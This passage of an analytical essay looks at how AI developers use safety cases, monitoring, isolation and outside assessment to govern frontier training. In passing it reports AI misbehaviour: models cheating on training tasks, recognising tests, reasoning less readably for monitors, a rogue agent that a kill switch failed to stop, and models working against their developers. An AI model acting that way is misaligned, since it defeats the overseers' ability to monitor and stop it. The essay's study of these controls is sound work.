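The result should last, since it applies to any future models that meet its assumptions, but it is harder to credit the safety case with causing it. Barnes found the problem through experiments, and the same three researchers had published an earlier version of debate in 2023, before AISI had published any sketches. Buhl and colleagues built their sketch on the new version, so the theorem seems to have helped the sketch more than the reverse. The sketch probably influenced the theory later, when AISI asked complexity theorists to work on stability.

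The paper is entirely theoretical. There is no public record of a company training a frontier model this way, or of anyone accepting the theorem as evidence in a safety decision. Under the test of productive steering, the paper's answer is durable but not yet used.

### Anthropic's two demands on itself

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained two demands for evidence, and they turned out very differently.

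The first concerned dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below one of its thresholds, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This happened in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released with its stronger protections. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and staff had to write a report on them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy had to approve the release. The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers.

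The best example of productive steering in frontier AI so far is some of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which Karnofsky credits to the company's old policy. Anthropic relied on these defences in a decision to release a model, and it has kept using classifiers on later models. But the defences protect against people misusing a model, so they don't show that the model itself is aligned. Everyone who had to approve the release also worked for Anthropic.

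The second demand, about alignment, was that Anthropic write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic's first sabotage report was in effect practice for writing one, but there is no public evidence that the report led to research on a question its writers couldn't answer.

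Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing its competitors and the difficulty of meeting such ambitious goals, and turned to risk reports for its own models. The timing is awkward because by September Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its own successors, which is close to the situation the affirmative case was meant for.

A risk report doesn't work as a gate, because a company can publish one that estimates a high risk and still go ahead.

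Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an internal council to approve a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's dangerous-capability levels. There is no public record of the council rejecting a safety case.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI took up safety cases later than the others and went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, came out about a week after it announced its second pause of the year. OpenAI wrote that no company should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or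 nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The fullest account of the procedure is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. A senior leader is accountable for both the safety case and the response to incidents, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, staff must start a plan to pause every affected run.

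Some of this addresses objections that critics of safety cases have raised for years. Leveson and Greenblatt worry about bias, which the dissenting report addresses by giving someone the job of arguing against the safety case. The York group would probably welcome the timing, because OpenAI's staff would have to write the safety case before training continues.

The guidelines also have a narrow scope. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover reinforcement learning only and leave out the use of a model by OpenAI's employees or its customers. Within that stage, they call for several kinds of work:

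| Subject | What OpenAI wants developers to do | Mostly engineering or research |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Find and repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and keep its written reasoning hidden from automated graders | Engineering |
| Alignment tests | Measure whether the model recognises tests, and block the run if it passes a set limit | Research, since existing measures are rough |
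| Isolation | Separate the model from other systems, attack the barriers to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter | Engineering |
| Monitoring | Catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause the run if nobody answers an urgent alert in time | Engineering, though it depends on research into readable reasoning |
| Serious incidents | Trace the behaviour to its cause, for example by removing one part of training and seeing whether it still appears | Research |

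The limit on recognising tests could steer research more than anything else in the guidelines. A company whose models kept exceeding it would have to learn how to make tests more convincing or how to judge a model that knows it is being watched. But OpenAI would set the limit itself and could raise it.

Mowshowitz thought that doing all of this in earnest would put OpenAI far ahead of where it was but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something harmful as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. OpenAI could then count these attempts, as HSE counted gas leaks.

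### From a north star to a permission check

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Control Room checks that the job still has permission before the model produces more output, and it can stop the job within 35 seconds of being instructed to. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests.

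This makes the requirement hard to ignore. The Ministry of Defence had no automatic system to ground a Nimrod if its safety case lapsed. But in September OpenAI described a proper safety case as something to work towards, and six weeks later every such job needed an approved one. The company may have become much better at writing safety cases in that time, but it seems more likely that it was approving documents that fell short of its own ideal. There is no public example that would let an outsider check.

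OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that safety cases and stricter demands for evidence of aligned behaviour slow down its releases. It mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. OpenAI doesn't say that a safety case led to that decision, and the September guidelines didn't cover releases. At the time, it attributed the decision to poor results on alignment tests, which a company could notice without writing a safety case.

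### What moved

Most of the visible change at OpenAI has been in monitoring and isolation. The company explained in November that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. It now thinks frontier training should run without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system so that staff can fix the weaknesses they find.

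An engineer would recognise this as weakening the claim until the evidence covers it. It is very hard to show that a model won't attack anyone, but a security team can start work this month on making sure it can't reach anyone. Cutting off the internet during training is inconvenient for OpenAI and may make the model less capable, but waiting for a breakthrough in alignment would set the company back much further.

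The same substitution is less attractive once the model is on sale, because many customers want an agent that can use the internet. OpenAI says that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access. The pressure to do alignment research should therefore be strongest at release, but the September guidelines didn't cover release. In November OpenAI described safety reviews at every stage, but it didn't publish what evidence of alignment a model needs to pass the final review.

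AISI doesn't expect monitoring and isolation to be enough indefinitely. It says control methods, as currently understood, stop working reliably beyond some level of capability because auditing becomes too hard for humans.

Monitoring already depends on an unsolved research problem. It works best when a model writes out reasoning that people or other models can follow, and newer models do this less reliably. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had just lost their jobs there, warns that the industry doesn't know how to develop models safely if it can't monitor them. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the decline in OpenAI's latest models, which is alignment research with an obvious use in safety decisions. But the three had started an influential paper on the subject before they joined the company, so the question didn't come from OpenAI's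 safety cases, though they may have made the answer more urgent.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants the first threshold for the whole industry to depend on the same question. Altman and Brockman argued that even a well-aligned system could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. A standard like this would encourage more research on monitoring and probably less on methods such as debate.

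The incidents of 2026 explain the timing of these changes better than the literature on safety cases does. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work before he resigned, says the company fixes problems when they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, one of his examples was a kill switch that failed to stop a rogue agent. Control Room provides a more reliable way to stop agents, although no source reports that this failure led to it. Robinson thinks AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries.

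Safety case research probably influenced the form of OpenAI's response. Wang led a team at UK AISI before she helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme, and Korbak's 2025 sketch relied on restrictions, monitoring and deliberate attacks on both, much as OpenAI does now. None of the three has said publicly which parts of the guidelines came from AISI, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

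### Who accepts the safety case

OpenAI wrote the guidelines, its staff write the safety cases, and its managers decide whether to accept them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions, but the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" by its internal advisory group. Giving several people a veto is better than relying on one person's approval, because any one of them can stop a run. But they work for a company that loses money and competitive position whenever they use their vetoes. There is no public record of a veto or a dissenting report stopping a run.

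A dissenting report also depends on staff feeling free to dissent. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also referred to another breach of trust that the letter doesn't mention. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the next person who has to write a dissenting report will know about the dismissals.

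Some outside scrutiny began in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will put six people in the company for four months to assess four claims:

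```
1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.

2. Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.

3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.

4. If a model reasoned about doing it, the monitors would notice.
```

These are nearly the claims that a safety case about scheming would need, and outsiders will test them on real models and training data. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. If Apollo finds that the evidence for one of the claims is weak and OpenAI funds research to strengthen it, that would be a much clearer example of steering alignment research than anything so far.

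The assessors can report a problem but can't stop a run. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

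State governments have tried to get an approver through the courts. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. California sued in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge could order a company to stop, but would need someone else to decide whether new guardrails were good enough.

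Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that an outside approver would solve the problem. His *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) considers a system in which auditors could halt development whenever they found a company's argument unconvincing. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects that auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and that companies would carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. He adds that a check at release does nothing about the theft of a model or its training methods. For now he would prefer simple limits, such as barring models from helping with AI research until six months after their creation.

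OpenAI's record gives him some support. In its only publicly known refusal to release a frontier model on alignment grounds, the company relied on a comparison with the previous model.
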